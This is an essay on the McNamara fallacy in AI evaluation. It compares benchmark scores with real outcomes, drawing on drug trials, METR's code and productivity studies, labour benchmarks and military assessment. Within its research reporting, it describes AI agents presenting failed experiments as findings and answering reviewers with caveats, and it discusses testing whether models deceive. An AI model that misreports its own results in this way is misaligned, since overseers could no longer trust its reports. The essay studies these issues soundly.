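Jannach and Bauer (2020) argued in *Escaping the McNamara Fallacy* that a recommender system's prediction may be accurate yet useful to no one. A shop gains little by recommending a product the customer was about to buy anyway, and it loses the chance to show her something she would not have found. The right songs for a listener also depend on whether she wants to relax or exercise, which her average ratings don't show. Yet of 117 papers on recommender systems at two general AI conferences in 2018 and 2019, more than 92 per cent relied entirely on stored data. Almost three in four papers did so even at the field's own conference, which explicitly welcomed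 studies with users.

The researchers knew about the problem. When Jannach and Bauer raised it with colleagues, typical replies were "we would need a real system to evaluate this" and "user studies are difficult". Reviewers also raised fewer objections to a paper with the standard experiment than to one with a new design. These researchers had taken the second step but not the third, since they did not think value to users was unimportant. They still fit Yankelovich's broader definition, because they judged algorithms by what was easy to measure.

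Companies that ran recommender systems had more reason than academics to look further. They measured clicks, purchases and time spent on the site, and reported sales increases of about 1 per cent to more than 500 per cent. Some of these measures are also flawed. For example, a misleading headline can attract clicks without satisfying any readers. The academic habits seem to have lasted. *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (Said, Pera and Ekstrand, 2025) argues that many of the failings a critic identified in 2011 persist in subtler forms.

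*Lessons from the trenches on evaluating machine learning systems in materials science* (Alampara, Schilling-Wilhelmi and Jablonka, 2025) lists Yankelovich's four steps and applies them to programs that predict the properties of materials. Researchers often score such a program only on the accuracy of its predictions, so it can do well by proposing an excellent material that no laboratory can make. The paper calls it "phantom progress" when scores improve but the technology does not become more useful.

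The stored answers can also be wrong in a consistent way. A material's band gap helps determine how it conducts electricity. Many data sets contain band gaps that researchers calculated instead of measuring, and the usual calculation gives values that are too low. Suppose it gives 2 units for a material whose measured gap is 3. A program that predicts 2 gets a perfect score, while one that predicts 2.9 appears badly wrong. Calculated values are popular because a computer can produce them in large numbers, whereas each measurement takes laboratory work.

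Alampara and colleagues also criticize their own work. They built ChemBench, a chemistry test for language models, by collecting questions from university exams and other sources, and then found it hard to say which skills it measured. Changing the scoring rule also changed the models' ranking. For their next benchmark, they wrote tasks to test specific hypotheses about what models could do. Like the recommender system examples, these show people taking the first two steps of the fallacy, but none shows a chemist who thinks it unimportant whether anyone can make a material.

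### Steps three and four: what people conclude from a score

The last two steps of the McNamara fallacy are beliefs, so a count of benchmark designs cannot show whether anyone holds them. There is good evidence that AI researchers as a group do not. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) collected about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 that were mainly about the faults of benchmarks, more than half of them from 2023 or later. Researchers would be unlikely to have written so much about unmeasured qualities if they thought those qualities did not exist.

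People who buy or use AI systems may not know about criticism of benchmarks. *LLMs in the Real World* (2026), on the use of language models in emergencies, warns that this criticism too often stays in academic circles while sellers advertise high scores. Specialists in machine translation learn from experience what quality to expect from a given score, but a newcomer might assume that a high score means the system no longer makes potentially fatal mistakes. A system that translates 99 of 100 evacuation messages perfectly might still turn "do not use the bridge" into "use the bridge" in the other one. Finding out how many buyers misread scores this way would require a survey.

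The fourth step is most dangerous in safety testing, where people want to know that something is absent. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, warns that flawed tests can make people too confident that a system is free of bias or deceptive behaviour. Suppose evaluators try 300 requests and the model never deceives them. A model that deceived people 1 per cent of the time would still produce this result in about 5 per cent of such tests. The result therefore cannot rule out a rate close to 1 per cent, or almost 10,000 deceptive answers in a million uses. Even this calculation assumes that the test requests resemble those people will make in practice. Like the school officials who said they had no evidence of a reading problem, an evaluator who reports "no evidence of deception" is right but has not shown that the problem is absent.

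An institution can also treat unmeasured qualities as unimportant, whatever its members believe. The European Union's AI Act gives benchmarks a role in checking the accuracy and robustness of high-risk systems and in deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. Eriksson and colleagues object that existing benchmarks concentrate on text and test a model once, although people use it repeatedly and alongside other software. If a company can show compliance with a good score, it could give less attention to a risk that appears only after weeks of use than to one that a benchmark measures.

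### Safety has no ready answer key

Lotfi and colleagues' 2026 position paper does not mention the McNamara fallacy, but it gives the most ambitious argument that AI research is taking the fallacy's later steps. The paper distinguishes the older question of whether machines can behave intelligently from the newer question of whether they can do so while also being safe, interpretable and aligned with human values. Researchers could make progress on the older question without agreeing on what intelligence is, because they could check whether a program had correctly identified a bird in a photograph or won a game of Go. People have to work out the standards for safety, interpretability and alignment by discussion, and they disagree.

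Lotfi and colleagues cite a proof that some reasonable definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once. A model that predicts which loan applicants will default might, in each of two groups, flag 80 per cent of those who would default and wrongly flag 20 per cent of those who would not.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would default | 50 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 40 | 16 |
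| Wrongly flagged | 10 | 16 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 50% |

The model's error rates are the same for both groups, which is one definition of fairness. But half of the flagged applicants in group B would have repaid, compared with a fifth in group A, so the model is unfair by another definition. More data about the applicants cannot show which definition the bank should use. A benchmark has to adopt one definition, and a model can then improve its score while becoming less fair by the other.

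Lotfi and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet shown that better scores on safety and alignment benchmarks mean real progress. The weak agreement among safety benchmarks fits this view. But Lotfi and colleagues separate safety from capability too neatly, because particular tasks of both kinds lack an answer key. Some safety questions have clear answers, such as whether a model sent a customer's password to a stranger, while some capability questions don't, such as whether an essay is good. Researchers also dispute the meaning of "reasoning".

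### Ideas that score badly

The other half of the argument is about research ideas. Lotfi and colleagues borrow "exaptation", the biological term for a trait that evolves for one purpose and later serves another. For example, jaw bones in the ancestors of early mammals became part of the ear. An idea can also prove useful for a problem nobody had in mind, but only if someone keeps working on it. If conferences and funders mainly reward high scores, ideas that score badly may disappear first. This would be the third step in practice, even if every reviewer privately valued the work. It could also make the fourth step come true, because a line of research that nobody funds eventually stops existing.

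Around 2000, neural networks looked weaker on the benchmarks of the day than a rival method, support vector machines, and most researchers switched. Neural networks later became the basis of modern AI. The mathematical core of backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, appeared in a 1970 master's thesis about rounding errors, written in Finnish. The 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, an influential method for producing images, did not claim to beat existing methods, and one reviewer doubted it was strong enough for the conference.

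However, people still tell the stories of these ideas because all of them succeeded. The stories show that a low score can be a poor guide to an idea's future, but not how often it is. A fair test would list the ideas that scored badly in 2000, whatever became of them, and count how many proved useful. The field would be wasting a great deal if three in ten had, but the benchmarks would be working well if only three in 10,000 had. Some of the examples also support the benchmarks. The conference accepted the 2014 paper, and the earlier low scores of neural networks for translation were probably accurate, since these networks became competitive only after computing power, data and training methods had improved.

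Lotfi and colleagues concede that nobody can observe discoveries that were never made. They compare the problem to conservation, where people protect many species because they cannot tell which will matter. They also cite evidence that the range of topics in AI research has stopped widening, though they accept that computing costs and corporate interests may be partly responsible. The comparison to conservation is a reason to keep some variety in research, but it gives no way to decide how much money should go to ideas that have not yet produced results.

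They credit benchmarking with helping to produce modern AI and don't call it a mistake. They mainly ask for other routes to recognition alongside it. For instance, a conference could accept some papers for their scores and others for their originality. They describe this as a hedge, which is easier to defend than a claim that the field has already lost something vital.

### Longer and more open-ended tests

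The charge that AI researchers measure only what is easy is weaker in 2026 than it was in 2024. The review by Bean and colleagues ends in 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at a conference. Some prominent newer tests set work that takes people hours or longer, such as the simulated office projects in AA-Briefcase. *MA-Bench* (2026), released in October, tests how well models plan operations, using packets of information about a scenario and marking rubrics.

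These tests still turn judgments into numbers. A rubric for an evacuation plan might have ten items worth one point each, including naming an assembly point and noticing that the only bridge on the route is closed. A plan that sends everyone to the closed bridge could still score nine out of ten. The people who wrote the rubric could give the bridge more weight, but only if they had thought about it in advance, and a model that spots a danger they missed earns nothing. *MA-Bench* at least makes such faults easier to find because it publishes its rubrics, briefs and verdicts along with the scenarios. A reader who thinks any plan that relies on the closed bridge should fail can re-mark the plans.

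## Testing convenient measures against real outcomes

A plan that earns full marks on a well-written rubric could still fail in a real evacuation. To learn how much the marks mean, evaluators have to compare them with field outcomes, the results people get when they use a system for real work. Medical researchers have a similar problem because trials that measure survival can take years. They often use a surrogate endpoint, a quickly measured result that stands in for the outcome patients care about. For example, blood pressure can stand in for strokes. McCredie and Scales (2016), in *Surrogate endpoints and competing risk of death in cardiac arrest research*, explain that the first studies of a new treatment typically use surrogates, and that the results help researchers plan larger trials of survival.

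### Drugs that corrected the heartbeat

A heart attack can leave damaged muscle that produces extra heartbeats, in which the left ventricle contracts before it has filled with blood. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that doctors thought they should treat these beats because they can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that quickly kills. A drug that suppressed the beats should therefore prevent sudden deaths. The reasoning was plausible, and a doctor could see on a heart trace that the drug was suppressing the beats. The article also discusses the philosopher Bennett Holman's argument that the case is an instance of massive sponsorship bias because of the drug industry's financial interests.

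An early trial of one such drug, lorcainide, gave a warning. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* reports its results after six weeks:

| | Lorcainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at the start | 48 | 47 |
| Died by week 6 | 9 | 1 |
| Had a heart recording in week 6 | 24 | 34 |
| Severe arrhythmia in that recording | 2 (8%) | 13 (38%) |

The investigators concluded that lorcainide was an effective treatment for arrhythmia, and noted that they had not designed the study to measure survival. But the last row covers only patients who were alive and still in the study. If deaths also count as failures, the drug failed in 11 of 33 patients (33 per cent) and the placebo in 14 of 35 (40 per cent), and most of the drug's advantage disappears. McCredie and Scales describe a similar problem in cardiac arrest research, where many patients die before anyone can measure the surrogate.

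The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested the reasoning on a much larger scale. According to *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*, it compared three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, with a placebo in patients who had survived a heart attack. The investigators first tried the drugs on each patient, and the main comparison included only people whose extra beats a drug had successfully suppressed. They then assigned these patients at random to that drug or a placebo. They stopped the encainide and flecainide part early, in 1989, and published the final counts in 1991, after an average follow-up of ten months:

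| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

The drugs had corrected the heartbeat but more than doubled the death rate, from 35 to 83 per 1,000 patients. Deaths from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, rose the most. An individual doctor could hardly have noticed the extra deaths, because about 92 per cent of patients taking the drugs survived and their heart traces looked better.

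*Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* attributes the deaths to scarred heart muscle and poor blood supply, which made the drugs dangerous. It also argues that doctors generalized too far from CAST. Most patients in the trial had recently had a heart attack, and only about a fifth had received each of the two main procedures for restoring blood flow. Guidelines nevertheless extended the warning to related drugs and other kinds of heart disease without relevant data. *Narrow therapeutic index drugs* adds that patients who took flecainide for a different group of rhythm disorders survived about as well over six years as patients at a research clinic. That comparison was not randomized, so it is weaker evidence than CAST, but it is a reason not to apply the trial's result to everyone who takes flecainide.

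### How researchers validate a surrogate

CAST showed that a surrogate can be a good predictor for patients and a bad guide to treatment. People with many extra beats after a heart attack were more likely to die, but suppressing the beats did not save them. To validate a surrogate, researchers therefore need to compare the effects of treatments. They collect many randomised trials and calculate two numbers for each, the treatment's effect on the surrogate (s) and its effect on the outcome (d). Then they fit a line:

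d = a + b·s

If the trials lie close to the line and b is clearly above zero, a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. The usual measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in d that the line accounts for. It runs from 0, when s does not help predict d, to 1, when every trial lies exactly on the line.

Cancer researchers often use progression-free survival, the time from a patient's entry into a trial until the cancer grows or the patient dies. In this invented example, two sets of four trials have identical effects on progression-free survival:

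| Trial | Extra months before growth or death | Extra months of life, first set | Extra months of life, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

In the first set, R² is 0.90, and the line predicts that a new drug that delays growth by three months will add two months of life. In the second, R² is 0.02, so the delay is almost useless for predicting survival. Yet in both sets, the patients whose tumours grew later could also have lived longer, because healthier patients tend to do better on both measures. A researcher who looked only at individual patients might approve the surrogate in both cases.

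Booth and Eisenhauer (2012) asked in the title of a *Journal of Clinical Oncology* article whether progression-free survival is "meaningful or simply measurable". Trials can measure it sooner than overall survival, and later treatments do not affect it. But patients may not feel any benefit from a delay in progression that appears only on a scan, particularly if the drug makes them ill. The measure is therefore most useful where trials have shown that a longer delay leads to a longer or better life.

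Even a well-validated surrogate may fail with a new kind of drug. If a drug shrinks tumours in the usual way but also damages the heart, survival could be much worse than we would predict from earlier trials, because none of them tested a drug like it.

### Applying the test to AI models

The AI equivalent of a treatment is a change to a model. The question is whether a change that raises the benchmark score also improves the field outcome, such as the share of the model's work that a company can use without repairs. In this invented example, three developers have each released an old and a new model:

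| Developer | Score, old to new | Usable work, old to new | Gain in score | Gain in usable work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 to 55 | 20% to 19% | 15 | −1 |
| B | 60 to 70 | 40% to 42% | 10 | 2 |
| C | 80 to 84 | 60% to 66% | 4 | 6 |

Across the six models, the correlation between score and usable work is 0.94. A company choosing between A's models and C's could safely rely on the score. But the developers whose scores rose most improved least in usable work, and a company that upgrades from A's old model because of the 15-point gain in score will get slightly less usable work.

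This could happen if C has more computing power and better data than A, which raise both figures, while A spent the past year training on problems like those in the benchmark. C's resources are like a patient's general health, and A's extra training is like a drug that acts only on the heart trace. A proper test would need many pairs of old and new models, and companies would have to assign real work to each model at random. Most existing studies instead compare scores with a more demanding judgment of the same models, though a few allow a rough look at gains.

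### Code that passes but is not ready to use

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared two ways of judging the same code. METR gave 18 tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent, a program that let Claude 3.7 Sonnet edit files and run commands by itself. The projects' maintainers, the people responsible for them, had needed an average of 1.3 hours per task. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests 38 per cent of the time, plus or minus 19 points.

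METR's staff then read 15 of the agent's attempts, including four that had passed. None was ready to merge into the project without further work. All of the four that had passed lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke formatting rules and two had other quality problems. One had a fault in its main function that the project's tests had missed. The staff estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four, about a third of the time the original work took. The agent's code may therefore have been useful, though it was far from finished.

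Four attempts are a very small sample, and METR's staff did not maintain these projects, which also have stricter standards than most software. METR (2026) repeated the comparison with four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark has 500 real problems from open-source Python projects and uses tests to check solutions. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches, or proposed changes, from five models without knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

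The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68 per cent of them. Some disagreement is normal in code review, so METR divided the models' approval rates by 0.68. If maintainers approve 34 per cent of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is 50 per cent.

Averaged over the five models, about 56 per cent of solutions passed the tests, but maintainers would have merged only about 21 per cent. The adjustment raises this to roughly 32 per cent, some 24 points below the test score. The size of the adjustment is uncertain because it depends on only 47 human patches. Their true approval rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 81 per cent, so a model's 34 per cent could become anything from 42 to 62 per cent after adjustment. METR did not include this uncertainty in its margins of error, but even an approval rate of 55 per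 cent, the most favourable to the models, leaves a substantial gap on average.

The study also gives a rough measure of how much successive models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 51 of the 95 problems, and its successor, Claude Opus 4, passed on 60. Yet the share that maintainers would merge hardly improved, because many of the additional passes had poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then passed on only three more problems than Opus 4 and improved mainly in code quality. These changes resemble those of the invented developers A and C.

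Across all five models, the approval rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score. The standard error was 5.5, so the difference could be due to chance, and it shrank when METR included only models that led the field at their release. The evidence that the approval rate and test score differ is much stronger than the evidence that they are improving at different rates.

METR does not claim that the models could not write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human programmer normally revises a patch after getting comments. An instruction to follow the project's style might also have prevented some rejections. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may write better code.

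### Tests that reject correct code

Tests can also score models too low. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 per cent of them (about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which can raise scores. METR's maintainer study appeared about two weeks after the audit (Baker, 2026, *Passing tests are not enough*). Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

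OpenAI described the cause in a July 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark built from real programming problems. Programmers write a test to check one particular change, often after a long discussion with colleagues, and have no reason to allow for other correct answers. A model gets only the problem description. If the description asks for a clear error message and the test expects the exact words "file not found", a program that reports "no such file" will fail.

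METR had found little sign of this problem. When its maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests, they found a valid one on only one of 27 problems. The two findings are compatible, because METR drew its patches from older models and OpenAI chose problems that strong models kept failing. In an invented benchmark of 100 problems, ten have tests that reject every correct solution:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
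|---|---|---|
| Problems it solves correctly | 40 | 90 |
| Correct solutions the tests reject | 4 | 9 |
| Score | 36 | 81 |
| Share of its failures that are really successes | 4 of 64, or 6% | 9 of 19, or 47% |

The faulty tests cause few of the weaker model's failures, which are mostly due to wrong code, but almost half of the stronger model's. An unchanged benchmark can therefore become less accurate as models improve. It can also accept untidy code on one problem and reject good code on another, and the total score does not show which mistake is more common.

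### Developers who felt faster

Code that maintainers would merge is still an intermediate result, since a company also wants to know whether AI helps its staff finish more work. METR tested this in 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks from their own projects, randomly choosing for each task whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (95 per cent interval 2 to 39 per cent; METR, 2026), but the developers thought afterwards that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster.

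Leading models at the time could solve 40 to 52 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, so a respectable score did not guarantee that a model would save time. But the developers in the trial knew their projects extremely well, and AI may help newcomers more. A trial of 16 people also cannot represent programmers in general.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The results pointed the other way:

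| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second experiment, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second experiment, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

*METR's developer productivity research* (2026) warns against reading this as proof of an 18 per cent gain. METR considered the new data unreliable because many developers refused to work without AI. Some would not join the experiment, and 30 to 50 per cent of those who did said they held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 alone. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made such choices more common.

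An experiment can miss a large gain if developers withhold the tasks that AI speeds up. If a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would halve the time on five and make no difference to the others, AI would save 25 per cent of his time overall. If he withholds four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the experiment will find a saving of only 8 per cent on the remaining six. METR therefore thought the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates, and that developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a separate analysis of the data, estimated a speedup of 6 per cent overall and 12 per cent on tasks where developers had expected AI to save much of the time. This is some evidence that withholding tasks lowered the measured speedup, since developers presumably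 withheld the ones where they expected AI to save the most time.

Surveys avoid this difficulty but again rely on people's impressions. In a 2026 survey by METR, the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. METR's staff gave lower estimates of value than any other group, possibly because they remembered the 2025 trial. Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during the months when the developers in the trial were slower with it. The two groups were different, and value is not the same as speed, but the comparison is a reason to treat the larger figures with caution.

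### More code, fewer extra releases

A company can also check a measure against its own records, if it counts something close to the result it wants. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), reported by MIT Sloan in September, found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads did not rise to match.

If a team used to make 100 code changes for every ten releases, gains of this size would mean 280 changes and 13 releases. Changes per release would rise from 10 to about 22. A manager who counted only changes would think the team had almost tripled its output, even though releases had risen by just 30%.

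The 180 per cent figure is the largest effect on activity, so the usual difference may be smaller. Each release may also contain more features than before, in which case counting releases understates the gain. But people still have to decide what to build, review the changes and fix problems, and faster coding does not by itself speed up that work. Downloads are a better measure of whether users want the result, though they also depend on advertising and competition, and a new program may take time to attract users.

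### Freelance projects and office tasks

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tried to bring the benchmark closer to real work by using 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including animations, building plans and product designs. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page gives an average completion time of 28.9 hours, though half of the projects took 11.5 hours or less. For each project, three experts compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's as at least equally good.

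When the index appeared in October 2025, the best system met this standard on six projects, or 2.5 per cent. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had met it on 38 projects, or 15.8 per cent, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 at 6.3 per cent. Some of this increase came from more generous test conditions. The original tests gave each system an hour and up to $30 of computing per project, while the newer ones allowed up to 24 hours and a larger budget, and added a second agent to criticise the work before submission. Opus 4.8 had these advantages too, so they cannot explain most of Fable 5's lead over it, though Fable 5 had a larger budget to cover its higher price.

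Human judges are expensive, so the index's makers also built an automated one. They adjusted it until it agreed with people on the average result for four earlier models, then tried it on two new ones. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the results:

| Model | Accepted by human judges | Accepted by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier models, combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
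| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The automated judge's ranking of the models still closely matched the human ranking, with a correlation of 0.90. But the judge greatly exaggerated how much the models had improved. Its acceptance rate rose by about 16 points from the earlier models to Opus 4.8, while the human rate rose by five. One reason was that the judge could not operate professional software reliably. For example, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that came from an image generator, and a judge had to open the accompanying 3D file to see that the 3D model was crude.

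OpenAI's GDPval and the Remote Labor Index give very different impressions of what AI can do. GDPval's tasks come from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025), and other experts compare the AI's work with a professional's. In results that OpenAI published in April 2026, GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9 per cent of these comparisons, Claude Opus 4.7 80.3 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.3 per cent. On the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.5 satisfied the judges on 6.3 per cent of projects.

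Both figures can be right because the two benchmarks use very different tasks. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) explains that GDPval tasks take people about seven hours on average and mostly involve research and writing. The Remote Labor Index consists largely of visual and audio work, where models are weaker, and its projects take much longer. But models did no worse on the index's projects that had taken people longer, so length alone does not explain the failures. METR's time horizon, which assumes that longer tasks are harder, therefore does not fit this kind of work.

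Neither benchmark measures outcomes in the field. The model receives complete instructions and submits its work once, without asking the client to clarify or revising a draft. Brand and Burnham expect models with higher scores to be more useful, mainly to people who delegate separate tasks to AI and check the results. Neither the tasks nor the judging supports an employer's reading of 84.9 per cent as the share of a job that AI can take over.

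### Research without an answer key

Most tests of whether AI agents can do AI research ask an agent to improve a known score. Agents have beaten expert humans at some of these tasks, such as speeding up the training of a small language model. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions with no such score. It used the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for the model and further credit for experiments. The original researchers then reviewed the paper the agent wrote.

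The agents did all the programming without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of two and one out of six. The agents had proposed sensible ideas, tested them on data sets that were too small or artificial, and presented the failures as findings. They usually responded to criticism in reviews by adding a caveat instead of changing the experiment. They also exceeded the paper length limits and stopped with more than half of their model credit unspent.

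The human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. But the agents had sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and none of those reviews recommended acceptance. This makes it less likely that the human reviewers were simply biased. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures.

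Two papers are too few to show how often agents fail at research. The study also has no human comparison under the same conditions, and a competent researcher might not have produced a publishable paper in six days either. But it does show that these agents could complete the part of the work that benchmarks usually score and still do badly at choosing what to test and recognising when an idea had failed.

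### What benchmark scores predict

Scores can still be useful despite the evidence of gaps. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws*, found that a single underlying dimension accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation in models' scores on a group of common benchmarks. They could also predict models' performance as agents from scores on simple tests, which suggests that the tests measure something more general than the ability to answer those particular questions. Desai and colleagues' finding that reasoning and knowledge benchmarks rank models similarly fits this view.

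In METR's first code study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate on real tasks was close to what its time horizon predicted. METR had used a separate set of tasks to estimate the model's 50 per cent time horizon at about an hour. The simple form of the curve, with b equal to 1, gives a 43 per cent chance of success on a 1.3-hour task. The real tasks averaged 1.3 hours, and the model passed the tests on 38 per cent of them. With a margin of 19 points, this is only a loose check, but it indicates that the real problems were not much harder than the artificial ones when a program marked both.

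Improvement also seems to be broad. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) analyzed more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering over 6,000 text-based tasks from the US government's classification of jobs. It found that AI had mostly improved steadily across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. If developers had merely trained their models to pass popular benchmarks, workers judging ordinary tasks from their own fields should have seen much less progress.

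These findings are about general ability, and a company usually has a narrower question. A model with a much higher score will probably be better at most things, just as a patient with a healthier heart trace will probably live longer. But a company can't infer from this how much of the model's work it can use, or whether the latest three-point gain is worth paying for.

### Results that are already old

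CAST's results still apply to encainide and flecainide because the drugs have not changed. AI developers often replace a model before anyone has finished studying it in use. None of these results covers GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, both from September 2026:

| Evidence | Newest AI it covers |
|---|---|
| METR's first code review | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| METR's study with maintainers | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
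| METR's first developer trial | Tools from early 2025 |
| METR's second developer experiment | Tools from late 2025 and early 2026 |
| GDPval, OpenAI's official results | GPT-5.5 |
| Remote Labor Index | Claude Fable 5 |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol |

The levels reported in the older studies are the least likely to still hold. The best result on the Remote Labor Index nearly doubled from one Claude model to another, and the returning developers in METR's second experiment appeared to have gone from losing time to saving it. Maintainers may no longer reject the same share of patches.

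## Repairs that were tried, and what they offer AI evaluation

When an organisation finds that its score is a poor guide, one repair is to count less and rely more on the judgement of people who know the work. The American military has tried this several times since Vietnam, but has repeatedly gone back to numbers.

### Numbers and narrative after Vietnam

By the end of the Vietnam War, defence leaders had dismissed formal assessment as useless, according to Mushen and Schroden. For the rest of the Cold War, the military relied mainly on reports of bomb damage and the commander's own estimate. Quantitative assessment returned in the 1990s. NATO analysts in Bosnia began by measuring how close each area was to normal life, using a town that the fighting had largely spared as their standard. Meanwhile, American planners were developing "effects-based operations", in the belief that better sensors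 and computers would let them predict and measure the effects of each action.

In Iraq, some analysts gave weights to their indicators and averaged them. Others coloured each indicator red, amber or green, which hid the reasons for the rating. In 2008 General James Mattis, who headed US Joint Forces Command, told his staff to stop using effects-based ideas. He argued that war has too many variables to predict an action's outcome scientifically. But the military had little to replace these ideas with, and Mushen and Schroden think this made assessment in Afghanistan worse.

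The NATO-led command in Kabul changed its method with almost every commander:

| From | Commander | Main method |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2009 | David McKiernan | Quantitative metrics combined by weighted average |
| Mid-2009 | Stanley McChrystal | Written judgments, with more weight on the views of field commanders |
| Mid-2010 | David Petraeus | Mostly quantitative metrics, shown on a scale from red to green |
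| Late 2011 | John Allen | Written definitions of progress, with explanations in prose |

The head of the command's assessment group said of the first method, "Our metrics suck." But each change of method also made it harder to compare one year with the next.

### Contextual assessment

Ben Connable, a former Marine intelligence officer and analyst at the research organisation RAND, proposed a more thorough break with counting. Small Wars Journal's *Embracing the Fog of War* (2012), a summary of his monograph, calls his alternative "contextual assessment". He objected mainly to headquarters adding up figures from places that had little in common. Strategic Studies Quarterly's *Embracing the Fog of War*, a review of the monograph, adds the example of roadside bombs. A rise in bombings might be a last effort by insurgents before they flee one village, but a sign that they are settling into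 another. The combined figure would mislead a general even if the counts from both villages were correct.

Contextual assessment works from the bottom up. Officers who know an area describe it in their own words and use numbers where they help. Connable gave an example from Vietnam in Williams, Bexfield and colleagues' *Innovation in Operations Assessment*, a NATO volume. In February 1968, American advisers in Phong Dinh province wrote a report that identified serious threats to the mission and recommended local ways to deal with them. Connable thought the report was no more subjective than a hamlet rating and probably far more accurate than a body count, because the advisers could write about what they knew and say what they didn't know.

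Connable had strong evidence against the existing system. One regional command in Afghanistan demanded more than 400 categories of figures from its units, and a senior assessment officer put the total across the country at over 2,000 in 2011. RAND researchers interviewed about 300 NATO officers and officials who produced or received assessments of the war, and none called the process useful or relevant to decisions. Some officials admitted making up data to meet the demand. Connable still credited quantitative analysis with saving thousands of lives in many wars when the goal was clear and the data were accurate, for example in research on detecting submarines in the Second World War.

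### A trial in Kabul

Allen's system in 2012 combined ratings with written judgment. Schroden, who helped design it, describes it in Williams and colleagues' volume. The commands below headquarters rated progress on each of the war plan's eight essential tasks from 1 to 5 in four areas: security, government, the economy and relations with neighbouring countries. Each level had a written definition. For the task of securing a particular area, level 1 in security might mean that the area was not secure, and level 5 that it was fully secure with little risk of slipping back. Most of the form was blank space where the command explained its choice and listed exceptions. Headquarters staff also answered seven broad questions in prose, with enough facts for a reader to reach roughly the same conclusion.

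The written levels dealt with a weakness of purely narrative reports. A unit that arrives in Afghanistan tends to report that conditions are worse than its predecessor claimed, and then to report steady improvement until it leaves. The next unit does the same, so the reports can show constant progress in a place that never changes. A fixed definition of level 3, for example, gives both units the same standard.

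Headquarters plotted the commands' ratings side by side so Allen could see where his subordinates disagreed and ask why. The first round, in January 2012, identified 11 problems that posed a high or extremely high risk to NATO's main goal. The five most serious went to a conference of commanders for discussion and decisions.

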